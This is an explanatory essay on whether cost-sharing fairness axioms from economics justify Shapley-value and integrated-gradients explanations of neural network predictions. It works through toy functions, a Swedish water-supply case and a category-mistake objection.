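# Whether fairness axioms from cost allocation justify explanations of neural network predictions

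## Dividing a cost and dividing a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which developers tune on data until the outputs are useful. An image classifier takes the brightness of thousands of pixels and returns a score for each possible label. A language model takes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for each token that might come next. Anyone who relies on such a score may want to know why the network produced it, but looking at the parameters rarely helps because there are too many of them and few mean anything on their own.

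Feature attribution is a widely used way to explain a neural network's prediction. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input, and the people who compute it interpret each number as that input's contribution to the output. For a photograph, the list usually appears as a heat map over the picture. For a loan application, it might be a table with plus 12 for income and minus 20 for a missed payment. Two of the best-known ways to compute the list are Shapley-value methods and integrated gradients. Their advocates defend both with axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable list should meet. These axioms come from economics, where theorists wrote them for dividing shared costs.

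### Two problems with one form

*Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) uses economists' standard model of cost sharing, which starts with a finite set N of agents. Agent i demands a quantity xᵢ of some good, and all the demands together, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), produce a joint cost C(x). The cost function C never falls when an agent demands more, and C(0) = 0, so zero demand costs nothing. A solution is a list of non-negative cost shares that add up to C(x). A cost-sharing method is a rule that picks a solution for every combination of demands and cost function, using no other information. Moulin and Vohra work with whole-number demands, while other writers allow any non-negative quantity. If each demand can only be zero or one, the problem becomes the classic cooperative game, in which a player is either in or out and the cost function assigns a number to every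 subset of players.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) sets out the problem of dividing a prediction in nearly the same terms. It takes a function f that represents the network, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a baseline input x′ to compare with x. An attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction. This definition doesn't specify what a contribution is, so the axioms have to.

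Attributing an outcome to one cause requires comparing it with what would happen without that cause. A network that takes 10,000 pixels cannot run with one missing, so its users choose a baseline, which is an input that stands for absence. For images this is often a solid black picture, and for text it is often an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) of all zeros.

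*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) maps the cost function to the model, the players to the features, and the cost shares to the attributions.

| | Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Players | people, firms, departments | features, pixels, tokens |
| What each player brings | a demand xᵢ | an input value xᵢ |
| Starting point | zero demand | a baseline x′, such as a black image |
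| Function | a cost function C that never falls as demands rise | a model f that may rise or fall |
| Total to divide | C(x) | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Result | cost shares, never negative | attributions of either sign |

The two columns do not match perfectly. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that a cost-sharing problem has a single set of demands, whereas in attribution the variables move from one set of values to another. They also note that an attribution, unlike a cost share, can sensibly be negative, because a model's output can fall as an input rises. The starting points differ too. Zero demand is a fact about the participants, who either ordered something or did not, while the person explaining the prediction has to choose the baseline.

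### The axioms

Let φᵢ(f) be the share that a method gives player i when the function is f, with the input and baseline held fixed. Both literatures rely mainly on four conditions.

- Completeness, which economists call efficiency or budget balance: the shares add up to the whole difference between output and baseline output. In symbols, φ₁(f) + … + φₙ(f) = f(x) − f(x′).
- Dummy: a player that never makes a difference gets zero. If changing xᵢ never changes f, whatever the values of the other inputs, then φᵢ(f) = 0.
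- Symmetry: players that are interchangeable get equal shares. If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f, and if xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ(f) = φⱼ(f).
- Additivity: the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each, so φᵢ(f + g) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(g). Linearity adds weights: φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g).

When each player is either in or out of the game, the same conditions apply to the value v(S) of each subset S of players. Player i is a dummy if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and players i and j are interchangeable if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither. Completeness requires the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value with all players in minus the value with none.

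Work on neural networks added a fifth condition, implementation invariance. Two networks that compute the same function, so that f(x) = g(x) for every x, must get the same attributions, φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g) for every i. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that economists take this for granted in cost sharing because they work directly with the cost function. The condition matters for networks because some attribution methods pass credit back one layer at a time, so their results can depend on how the network computes the function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁·x₂·x₃ with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃, a layer-by-layer method that splits each product equally gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network starts with x₂·x₃ instead, x₁ gets half. The function is the same in both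 cases, and a method that depends only on the function gives a third to each input.

Given linearity, the mismatches in the table matter little for the mathematics. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that an attribution problem reduces to two cost-sharing problems if the model's derivatives are bounded, the method is linear, and its results do not depend on the units or zero points of the inputs. They first shift the inputs so that the baseline is zero, and flip the sign of any input that is then negative. Next they add to the model a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls as any input rises. The sum and the linear function both qualify as cost functions, so each can be shared among the players, and a player's attribution is its share of the first cost minus its share of the second. For example, suppose f = x₁ − x₂, with a zero baseline and positive inputs. Adding x₁ + x₂ gives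 a cost of 2x₁, which player 1 pays in full. When the cost x₁ + x₂ is shared, each player pays for its own demand. Subtracting the second set of shares from the first leaves x₁ for player 1 and −x₂ for player 2. In this construction, a player's attribution is negative when its share of the first cost is smaller than its share of the second.

### Two formulas

The Shapley value starts from a value function v, the rule that gives a number to every subset of players. When people share a cost and each is either in or out, the value function comes with the problem: v(S) is what it would cost to serve only the members of S. For a model, somebody has to construct it. In the baseline game, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. In the conditional game, v(S) is the model's average output over data that agree with x on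 the inputs in S. Whichever it is, the share of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out player i, and s is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount by which the total changes when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, in an order drawn at random. The weight is the chance that exactly the members of S have arrived when i turns up. With three players, i arrives first in a third of the orders, so the empty set has weight 1/3. Each single other player has weight 1/6, and the pair of others has weight 1/3. The weights add up to 1, which makes the Shapley value an average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition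 formed at random". The drawback is the number of subsets, which doubles with every added player. For anything as large as an image, software has to sample orders or use some other approximation.

Integrated gradients uses slopes. The obvious way to measure an input's influence on a network is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that input changes a little. But a gradient at one point can mislead badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that looks only there gives x no credit, although x is responsible for the entire rise. Their remedy is to collect the gradient all the way from baseline to input:

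φᵢ(f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output in the direction of input i. The integral averages those slopes, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance that input i has moved. In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the shares always add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

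With the baseline at zero and a cost function in place of the model, this is the Aumann-Shapley rule. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) illustrates the rule with a factory that makes all its goods in fixed proportions, starting from nothing and ending at the quantities its customers ordered. The price per unit of each good is its marginal cost averaged over the production run, and a customer pays that price times the quantity ordered.

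Integrated gradients can be derived from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each input's change from its baseline to its actual value into m small steps and treat every step as a separate player. The Shapley value of this larger game averages over random orders of taking the steps. As m grows, nearly all of these orders stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients.

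### One example, read twice

Take f = x₁ + x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The output is 2 + 6 = 8 and the baseline output is 0, so there are 8 units to divide.

The Shapley values of the baseline game depend on four outputs of the function: 0 with neither input present, 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone, and 8 with both. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5 for x₁ and (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for x₂.

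For integrated gradients, the straight line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂, which is 1 + 3α on the line and averages 2.5. Multiplying this average by the distance 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 5. The slope for x₂ is x₁, which is 2α on the line and averages 1. Multiplying this average by the distance 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 3.

The axioms give the same split without either formula. Additivity allows the two parts of f to be split separately. In the part x₁, worth 2, x₂ is a dummy, so completeness gives the whole 2 to x₁. In the part x₁·x₂, worth 6, each input alone produces 0 and both together produce 6, so they are interchangeable in the game and symmetry gives 3 to each. The totals are again 5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

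Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two formulas agree exactly when the function is a sum of products in which no variable occurs twice, plus any functions of single variables. This example has that form, but deep networks generally do not, so the two methods usually give different lists on a real network.

Now suppose the function is a bill. A transport department books x₁ vans, and a safety department orders x₂ inspections for every van. Each van and each inspection costs 1,000 euros, so with two vans and three inspections per van, the company owes 8,000 euros. The cost of the inspection programme depends on both departments, because it rises with every van and is zero if there are none. Under either rule, transport pays 5,000 euros and safety pays 3,000. In Samet and Tauman's terms, the price is 2,500 euros per van and 1,000 euros for each round of inspections. The departments may disagree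 about whether that is fair, but once they accept it, the finance office moves the money and the matter is closed. Nobody supposes that there was a true figure for the safety department's share that the rule might have got wrong.

Now suppose the same function is a score. A toy program rates the tone of product reviews, with x₁ standing for the word "good" and x₂ for the word "very". "Good" alone scores 2, "very" alone scores 0, and "very good" scores 8. The same arithmetic attributes 5 to "good" and 3 to "very". But no one has anything to pay, and the score is 8 however it is divided, so the two numbers are useful only for understanding the program. A reader can compare them with how the program behaves. Deleting "very" from "very good" lowers the score by 6, while adding "very" to an empty review doesn't change it. The 3 is the average of those two effects, and no single deletion or addition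 produces it. It could still be a good summary of what "very" does, but that claim needs a justification other than agreement between the parties, since words can't agree to a division.

### How the rules reached neural networks

Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953, in a paper on games with any number of players. He used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* reproduces: symmetry, linearity, and a condition that combines completeness and dummy. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, Aumann and Shapley (1968) extended the value to games with so many small players that no single one matters, and their 1974 book established the resulting rule in the literature.

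The first uses of Aumann-Shapley prices were practical, and the axioms for cost allocation came later. Samet and Tauman report that Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed the prices for setting telephone rates, and that Cornell University adopted them for its internal phone bills. Billera and Heath then showed, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, that exactly one procedure has four properties they thought desirable. Mirman and Tauman independently reached a similar result.

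Cost-sharing methods were adapted to explain predictions in stages. Sun and Sundararajan used the cost-sharing model to explain why a quantity had changed. Their opening example is a firm's spending on an imported good, calculated as the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The manufacturing department affects the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price, so the firm could use the attributions to assign blame or set bonuses. The example still involves money and people who are responsible for their variables. The paper also covers only functions that are known exactly and "not learned from data".

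By 2017 that restriction was gone. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought six existing explanation methods under one definition and argued that only Shapley values meet three conditions within it. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness gives zero to an absent input. Consistency means that an input's attribution cannot fall if its marginal contributions have all risen or stayed the same. Others had already used Shapley values to explain predictions, but Lundberg and Lee's version, called SHAP and computed for the conditional game or an approximation to it, became the usual reference. In the same year Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients and noted that the method corresponds to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would separate the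 failings of the explanation from the failings of the model and the oddities of the altered inputs used in the test.

Both methods now have many variants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works, nearly all from before 2025, and describes versions of the Shapley value for decision trees, deep networks and models that the user can only query, as well as versions of integrated gradients with other paths and baselines. Sarpong and Commey treat it as mathematically settled that integrated gradients is a cost-sharing rule with inputs in the role of participants. They also insist that every attribution method rests on assumptions. For integrated gradients, one of these is the choice of baseline. If f = x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 1), the method assigns half of the output to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but all of it to x₂ when the baseline is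 (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey consider both answers correct, each for the comparison with its own baseline.

The formulas therefore apply to scores as well as bills, and their proofs largely do too. Economists who recommend one of these rules also give reasons why people who share a bill should accept it. Do those reasons still hold when a score is divided among pixels or tokens?

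## Why people who share a cost might accept the axioms

Suppose three neighbouring towns need more water. Town A could build its own waterworks for 6.5 million dollars, town B for 4.2 million and town C for 1.5 million, a total of 12.2 million. One plant for all three would cost 10.6 million, so building together saves money, but the towns have to agree on who pays what. The example comes from Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), who compared ways of sharing such costs in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*. They argue that the division should be fair because the people who pay have to cooperate, so a reasonable test of a method is whether those people would agree to it in principle.

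Town A has good reason to refuse a split by population, even though such a split looks fair at first. With two thirds of the inhabitants, A would pay 7.07 million, but it can build alone for 6.5 million. Groups of towns can have the same reason to refuse. A and B could build a plant for two at 10.3 million, so if their shares come to more than that, they are better off without C.

Each share also has a lower limit. Adding C to a plant for A and B raises the cost from 10.3 to 10.6 million, so if C pays less than 0.3 million, the other two are subsidising it. When the shares add up to the whole bill, the upper and lower limits are equivalent, because C pays less than 0.3 million exactly when A and B together pay more than 10.3 million. Game theorists call the set of divisions that respect these limits for every group the core. Young and colleagues note that the two limits still have different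 justifications. The upper limit matters because participants can leave, while the ban on subsidies is an idea of fairness that applies even when a government forces everyone to take part.

### The reason for each axiom

Completeness ensures that the towns' shares add up to exactly the cost of the project. If the contractor charges 10.6 million and the shares come to 10 million, somebody else has to pay the remaining 0.6 million. A surplus does less harm. *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a plain-language report from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), describes a scheme in which towns submit sealed bids for a place in a project and pay what they last bid. The bids may add up to more than the cost, and the managers can then keep the extra money as a reserve or return it. So economists are willing to let the shares differ from the cost if they gain something by it,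 such as honest information about what each town would pay.

Under the Dummy axiom, people who cause no cost pay nothing. Moulin and Vohra call this the "central equity postulate" of Shapley's theory and connect it with the familiar objection to cross-subsidies. They also describe a rival principle, that people with equal demands should pay the same even if one is more expensive to serve. The two principles are incompatible, but postal services use both. They charge the same for a letter to a remote farm as for one across town, and more for a letter abroad.

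The choice between them can be political. Salant and Watkins (1996), in *Cost-Allocation Principles for Pipeline Capacity and Usage*, discuss a uniform toll on gas pipelines in Alberta, which the regulator upheld because it encouraged drilling in remote areas. They object that the toll in effect taxes producers close to the market. A firm that needs only a short stretch of pipe may build its own, even though letting it use the existing line would cost society less.

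Symmetry requires that two towns pay the same if they are interchangeable in the cost function, even if one is rich and the other poor. C adds 1.5 million to the cost if it signs up first, but only 0.3 million if it signs up after A and B. Every town would like to be last, and none has a better claim to that place than the others. The Shapley value averages each town's added cost over all six orders, which gives 6.03 million for A, 3.53 million for B and 1.03 million for C. Salant and Watkins add that equal treatment can backfire, because a special rate may keep a user on the system who would otherwise leave.

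The additivity axiom concerns bookkeeping. Suppose two towns draw water from a lake through the same pipe, with Lakeside on the shore and Upton further along. Lakeside uses three times as much water as Upton, so its water costs more to treat and pump. The yearly costs, in thousands of euros, are as follows.

| | Upton alone | Lakeside alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital costs | 60 | 20 | 60 |
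| Running costs | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 140 |

One natural rule is to divide each bill in proportion to what each town would pay alone. Upton then pays 45 of the capital costs and 20 of the running costs, for a total of 65. Lakeside pays 15 and 60, for a total of 75. But if the treasurer combines the two bills in a single account, the towns' stand-alone costs are equal and each pays 70. Each town's share changes by five thousand euros a year depending on how the treasurer keeps the books, so each has a reason to argue about the bookkeeping.

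Under the Shapley value, the towns have nothing to argue about, because they pay the same whether capital and running costs are divided separately or in a single account. Upton adds 60 to the capital costs if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it pays the average, 50, and Lakeside pays 10. The running costs are again 20 for Upton and 60 for Lakeside, so each town pays 70 in total. Young and colleagues combined such costs when they estimated the cost of a water network. They converted the cost of pipes and pumps into yearly amounts, at 6 percent interest over 20 years, and added the cost of electricity.

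Additivity by itself does not favour the Shapley value. Moulin and Vohra point out that charging everyone a fixed percentage and dividing the bill in proportion to demand are also additive. The dummy axiom rules these methods out, and together the two axioms have a consequence that Salant and Watkins consider important for fairness. Suppose a pipeline company builds a branch for only a few customers. The other customers are dummies with respect to the branch, so they pay nothing for it. By additivity, the branch then adds nothing to their total bills.

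### A water supply in southern Sweden

Young and colleagues tried seven methods on the real case of supplying water to 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden. They planned a joint system from the standpoint of 1970, to meet the extra demand that forecasters then expected by 1980. Since 18 municipalities can form 262,143 different groups, the researchers merged them into six units based on geography and existing pipes. They estimated the lowest cost of supplying every combination of the six. Acting alone, the units would have spent a total of 108.61 million Swedish kronor, while a joint system would have cost 83.82 million.

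Two of the seven methods divide the bill by population or by demand. A third, SCRB (separable costs-remaining benefits), was in regular use for reservoirs in the United States. Each participant first pays its marginal cost, which is what it adds to the cost of serving all the others. The participants then split the remainder in proportion to how much more each would have been willing to pay. The fourth method is the Shapley value, and the other three are versions of the nucleolus. The nucleolus considers how much each possible group saves compared with building on its own, and makes the smallest of these savings as large as possible. The "weak" version measures a group's saving per member, and the "proportional" version measures it against what the group could have saved by itself.

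The table shows the shares in millions of kronor. Each unit has the name of its main municipality.

| | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
| By demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 |
| SCRB | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 |
| Shapley | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
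| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
| Weak nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |
| *Cost of going alone* | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |
| *Marginal cost* | 17.36 | 9.85 | 0.82 | 6.40 | 12.89 | 14.06 |

If the cost were divided by population, Malmö would pay 34.22 million, although it could build alone for 20.81 million. Ängelholm would pay 10.13 million, although including it adds 17.36 million to the cost. Population doesn't reflect access to water. Malmö and Helsingborg own the two existing lake systems, while Ängelholm and Trelleborg are far from any major source.

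SCRB charges every unit less than its stand-alone cost, but it charges some groups more than they would pay on their own. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could supply themselves for 27.26 million kronor, and under SCRB they would pay 29.80 million. Under the Shapley value they would pay 27.69 million, which is still 430,000 kronor more than a system of their own. So a division can meet all four axioms and still give some participants a reason to leave. All three versions of the nucleolus give a division in the core whenever the core is not empty.

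Next the researchers supposed that the project ran 4 million kronor over budget. They considered it a basic requirement that nobody should pay less because the total had gone up. SCRB and the ordinary nucleolus both fail this requirement, since Kävlinge's share falls by 160,000 kronor under SCRB and by 490,000 under the nucleolus. Under the Shapley value, all six units pay an equal part of the overrun, about 670,000 kronor each. The overrun occurs only if all six take part, so it can be treated as a separate cost function in which they are interchangeable. Symmetry divides it equally, and additivity adds the result to the old shares. Young and colleagues doubt that this is fair, because the units have very different stakes in the project. They would rather divide the overrun in proportion to what each participant saves by joining, as the proportional nucleolus does.

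That method came out best among the more sophisticated ones. The weak nucleolus can give part of the savings to a participant too remote to contribute any. SCRB, the official American method, "may be one of the worst" from a normative standpoint. The study concludes that no single method is best. Dividing costs by population or demand can be preferable if everyone thinks the criterion is fair and nobody disputes the figures, because the game-theory methods are complicated and need cost estimates that may not exist. The Swedish planners chose to divide costs by population.

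### Doubts about dividing joint costs at all

Some economists have held that no division of joint costs is economically justifiable. For this view, Young and colleagues cite Ransmeier, who wrote about the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams in 1942, and Thomas, who wrote for accountants in 1974. They reply that somebody has to pay for the dam, so its cost must be divided somehow. That is a reason to choose some division, and perhaps to prefer one that people will accept, but not a reason to think that any division is the true one. The IIASA report likewise says that decision makers need "not the correct answer to cost allocation, which does not exist", but a reasonable one.

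Other doubts concern additivity. Endriss (2025) says in the course slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games* that the arguments for completeness, symmetry and dummy are convincing, but that "some may disagree" about additivity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook for describing additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy).

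The other axioms each concern a single bill, while additivity links how people divide two separate bills to how they divide the sum. People who share several projects often treat them as a package. A town may accept a poor deal on the pipeline because the same neighbours are giving it a good one on the bus service. If they negotiated the two together, the outcome needn't be the sum of what separate negotiations would have produced.

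Without additivity, however, the other axioms would allow a rule that Kumar and colleagues describe, which separates out the dummies and splits the rest of the bill equally. Lakeside would then pay 30 of the 60 in capital costs, although its own pipe would cost only 20.

The bookkeeping argument requires full additivity only if every possible way of splitting the accounts must give the same bill. The researchers in Skåne needed a weaker condition. Each municipality there needs some local pipes and pumps however it gets its water, and it is often unclear whether a given pump belongs to the local network or the shared one. The researchers therefore wanted a method whose result would not depend on where the planners drew that line. The Shapley value meets this requirement, but so do all three versions of the nucleolus, which are not additive.

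Basteck and Huettner (2023) do not use additivity. They keep completeness, symmetry and dummy, and add two requirements against manipulation. In cost-sharing terms, no group may gain by shifting costs among its own subgroups or by making itself more expensive to serve. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets all the requirements. For people worried about manipulation, this is a better argument than convenience, but it assumes that there are participants who might manipulate the costs.

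In the survey *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, Moulin (2002) shows that, loosely speaking, every additive cost-sharing method corresponds to a way of rationing, such as a rule for dividing a bankrupt firm's remaining money among its creditors. If each creditor gets the same fraction of its claim, the corresponding method is the Aumann-Shapley rule. If the creditors stand in a random queue and each takes its full claim until the money runs out, it is the Shapley-Shubik rule. Additivity therefore leaves open a choice between different ideas of what is fair to claimants. Moulin also calls non-additive methods a promising direction for research, which suggests that economists consider the axiom open to question.

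### Shared facilities

*Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2018) gives a different defence of the Shapley value, one that does not, at least on the surface, rely on sums of games. It considers facilities that each cost the same however many people use them. For example, identical planes might fly to different cities, each of which needs one runway. Dubey asked high-school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians who should pay for such facilities, and reports that they all said to split the cost of each facility equally among its users.

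Splitting the cost of each facility equally among its users always gives the Shapley value. In the lake example, both towns use the first stretch of pipe, which costs 20, and only Upton uses the rest, which costs 40. Lakeside pays 10 and Upton pays 10 + 40 = 50, as before. Dubey proves that any cost function can be written as a list of facilities like this one, and that equal splitting then gives the Shapley value of the original problem.

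For the lake this is persuasive, because the two stretches of pipe exist. But the theorem also covers cases where the facilities are fictional. Take the three towns from the beginning. B and C could build together for 5.3 million, but A and C save nothing by cooperating, because B lies between them, and a plant for the two would cost 8.0 million. The only list of facilities that reproduces all these figures, in millions of dollars, is this:

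| Users | Cost of the facility |
|---|---|
| A only | 5.3 |
| B only | 2.6 |
| C only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 1.2 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 1.2 |
| A, B and C | −0.8 |

Equal splitting gives A 5.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.27 = 6.03 million, which is its Shapley value. But A and C don't actually share a plant, and no real plant has a negative cost. Dubey treats negative costs as subsidies and accepts an unrealistic story as long as it is consistent and gives the right total for every group. This relies on an axiom Dubey takes from a 1951 paper by Shapley, under which the division may depend only on what each group would have to pay, not on how those costs arise.

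Anyone who accepts this axiom can extend the students' answer from runways to any cost function, but a critic who rejects it can object that the students were judging real runways and that their answer is no evidence about imaginary ones. Dubey's method also calculates each facility's cost separately, which has much the same effect as assuming additivity. The defence therefore makes additivity look natural for a bill made up of real, separate items, but gives less support for it when someone has to break the bill up into fictional ones.

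### Reasons that need people and reasons that do not

Some of these arguments work only if the players are people, or organisations that act for people. Others are structural, meaning they depend only on the form of the function, whatever its variables stand for.

| | Reason that needs people with claims | Structural reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The supplier wants full payment, and outsiders shouldn't have to cover a deficit. | The shares are parts of a total, with nothing left over. |
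| Dummy | Nobody should pay for what others use. | A variable that never changes the function has no effect to record. |
| Symmetry | People with equal claims deserve equal treatment. | Nothing in the function distinguishes the two variables. |
| Additivity | Nobody should gain or lose by the way the treasurer keeps the accounts. | The result is the same however someone splits the function into parts. |
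| Staying in the core | No group should have a reason to leave. | None |

The structural reasons for dummy and symmetry are hard to dispute if a method may use only the function. The structural reason for additivity is weaker, because it describes a convenient property without showing that a method is wrong to lack it. In the lake example, the lack of additivity was objectionable because Upton or Lakeside lost five thousand euros.

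Completeness depends on people in another way. The municipalities in Skåne had to divide the whole 83.82 million kronor because they could not get the water system without paying for it. The structural reason applies only after somebody has decided to divide a total, and it doesn't explain why anyone should divide one.

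## The argument for carrying the axioms over, and the category-mistake objection

Textbooks and lectures often move directly from dividing payments to explaining predictions. In slides on explainable AI, Lee (2022) lists completeness and symmetry under "Fairness axioms". *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) introduces the Shapley value as the only fair way to divide a company's profit among its employees. A few lines later, it lists what "a fair explanation should" do, such as treating every feature equally and giving no importance to features the model doesn't use. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) still presents the axioms as "minimal requirements of fairness and consistency".

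The step from employees to features relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Attribution has the same form as cost sharing.
2. The axioms are right for cost sharing.
3. Whatever is right for cost sharing is right for any problem of the same form.

If all three premises are true, the axioms are right for attribution. The second is true only with reservations, since economists disagree about additivity and the planners in Skåne ended up dividing the cost by population. If we grant it anyway, the argument depends on the first and third premises, and a theorem supports the first.

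### From one score to two bills

Sundararajan and Najmi reduce an attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems, and the reduction also works when the inputs interact. For example, a toy program might rate product reviews with the function f = x₁·x₂ − 2·x₂, where x₁ stands for "slightly" and x₂ for "bad". "Slightly" alone scores 0, "bad" alone scores −2, and "slightly bad" scores −1. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The function f itself can't be a cost function, because the score falls when "bad" appears.

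The toy program needs no shifting or flipping, because its baseline is already zero and its inputs are positive. Suppose another model takes a temperature, with a baseline of 5 degrees and an input of 2. Subtracting 5 puts the baseline at 0 and the input at −3. Flipping the sign turns the input into 3, so the new variable is the number of degrees below the baseline. The model's formula is adjusted to match, so its outputs stay the same. The published proof has a small error here, because it flips an input only if the original value is negative, and 2 is not. The step works if the test is instead whether the input lies below its baseline.

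The linear function the proof adds must rise at least as fast as the score ever falls. Between the baseline and the input, the slope of f is x₂ in the direction of "slightly" and x₁ − 2 in the direction of "bad". The lowest value either slope reaches is −2, so adding 2x₁ + 2x₂ is enough. The sum of f and this function is 2x₁ + x₁·x₂, which never falls as either input rises.

There are now two cost functions, the sum and the linear function. In the first, "slightly" costs 2 by itself, "bad" costs 0 by itself, and the two together cost 3, with the extra 1 split between them. In the second, each word's share is its cost by itself. Subtracting the second set of shares from the first gives the attributions.

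| | "slightly" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 2x₁ + x₁·x₂ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shares of 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attributions | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The subtraction is reliable only if the method is linear. Suppose each cost is divided in proportion to what each word would cost alone. "Slightly" is then assigned all 3 of the first cost and 2 of the second, so the attributions are 1 and −2. But 5x₁ + 5x₂ would have worked as well as 2x₁ + 2x₂, and with it the proportional rule gives 0.625 and −1.625. The Shapley value, which is linear, gives 0.5 and −1.5 with either function.

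The shifting and flipping depend on the theorem's other assumption, that attributions don't change with an input's units or zero point. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of temperature, which should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

The theorem therefore supports the first premise for methods that are already linear and don't depend on the choice of units. It assumes linearity, so it can't be a reason for linearity. It lets mathematicians prove a result about one problem and apply it to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues do this when they apply a theorem about cost sharing to their own method.

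However, reasons that apply to one problem don't necessarily apply to another of the same form, and the third premise requires that they do. Two neighbours who both claim a strip of land ten metres wide can settle fairly by taking five metres each, because they can both accept the result. Two surveyors who disagree by ten metres about where an old boundary ran could use the same arithmetic to agree on the midpoint, but their agreement wouldn't show that the boundary ran there.

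### Claims, bills and the choice to take part

A category mistake is treating a thing as if it belonged to a kind to which it does not belong, as when someone asks how much the number seven weighs. The label suits an objection to the third premise. Two papers make most of the case for that objection, although neither uses the phrase. Kumar and colleagues argue that the game in which features are players does not match the uses people propose for the answer, and that good game-theoretic properties don't by themselves solve the problem of feature importance. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, accept that comparing features to players looks intuitive at first, but say that several core concepts of game theory "may be irrelevant or misleading" for interpreting a model.

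The simplest version of the objection is that a pixel given too small a number has no claim against anyone, whereas a town that pays too much has a claim against the other towns. A misleading number harms the reader. Talk of fairness can also draw attention away from the person who may have been treated unfairly. When a bank turns down a loan, that person is the applicant, but the axioms treat income, age and the missed payment as the players. A list can satisfy the axioms in dividing the score among these players while the model discriminates against people over sixty.

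Another version of the objection is that the cost of a dam has to be divided because somebody must pay it, whereas nothing similar forces anyone to divide a score. A reader of the toy program's ratings could look at the scores for the empty review, for each word alone and for both words together. A text of 20 tokens has more than a million such scores, so a summary is useful. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe choosing a rule as choosing how to summarise the values of all the subsets in one number per feature. But the numbers in a summary don't have to add up to any particular total. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, and they give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. Even then, the customer pays the whole premium, so it doesn't have to be divided among the features.

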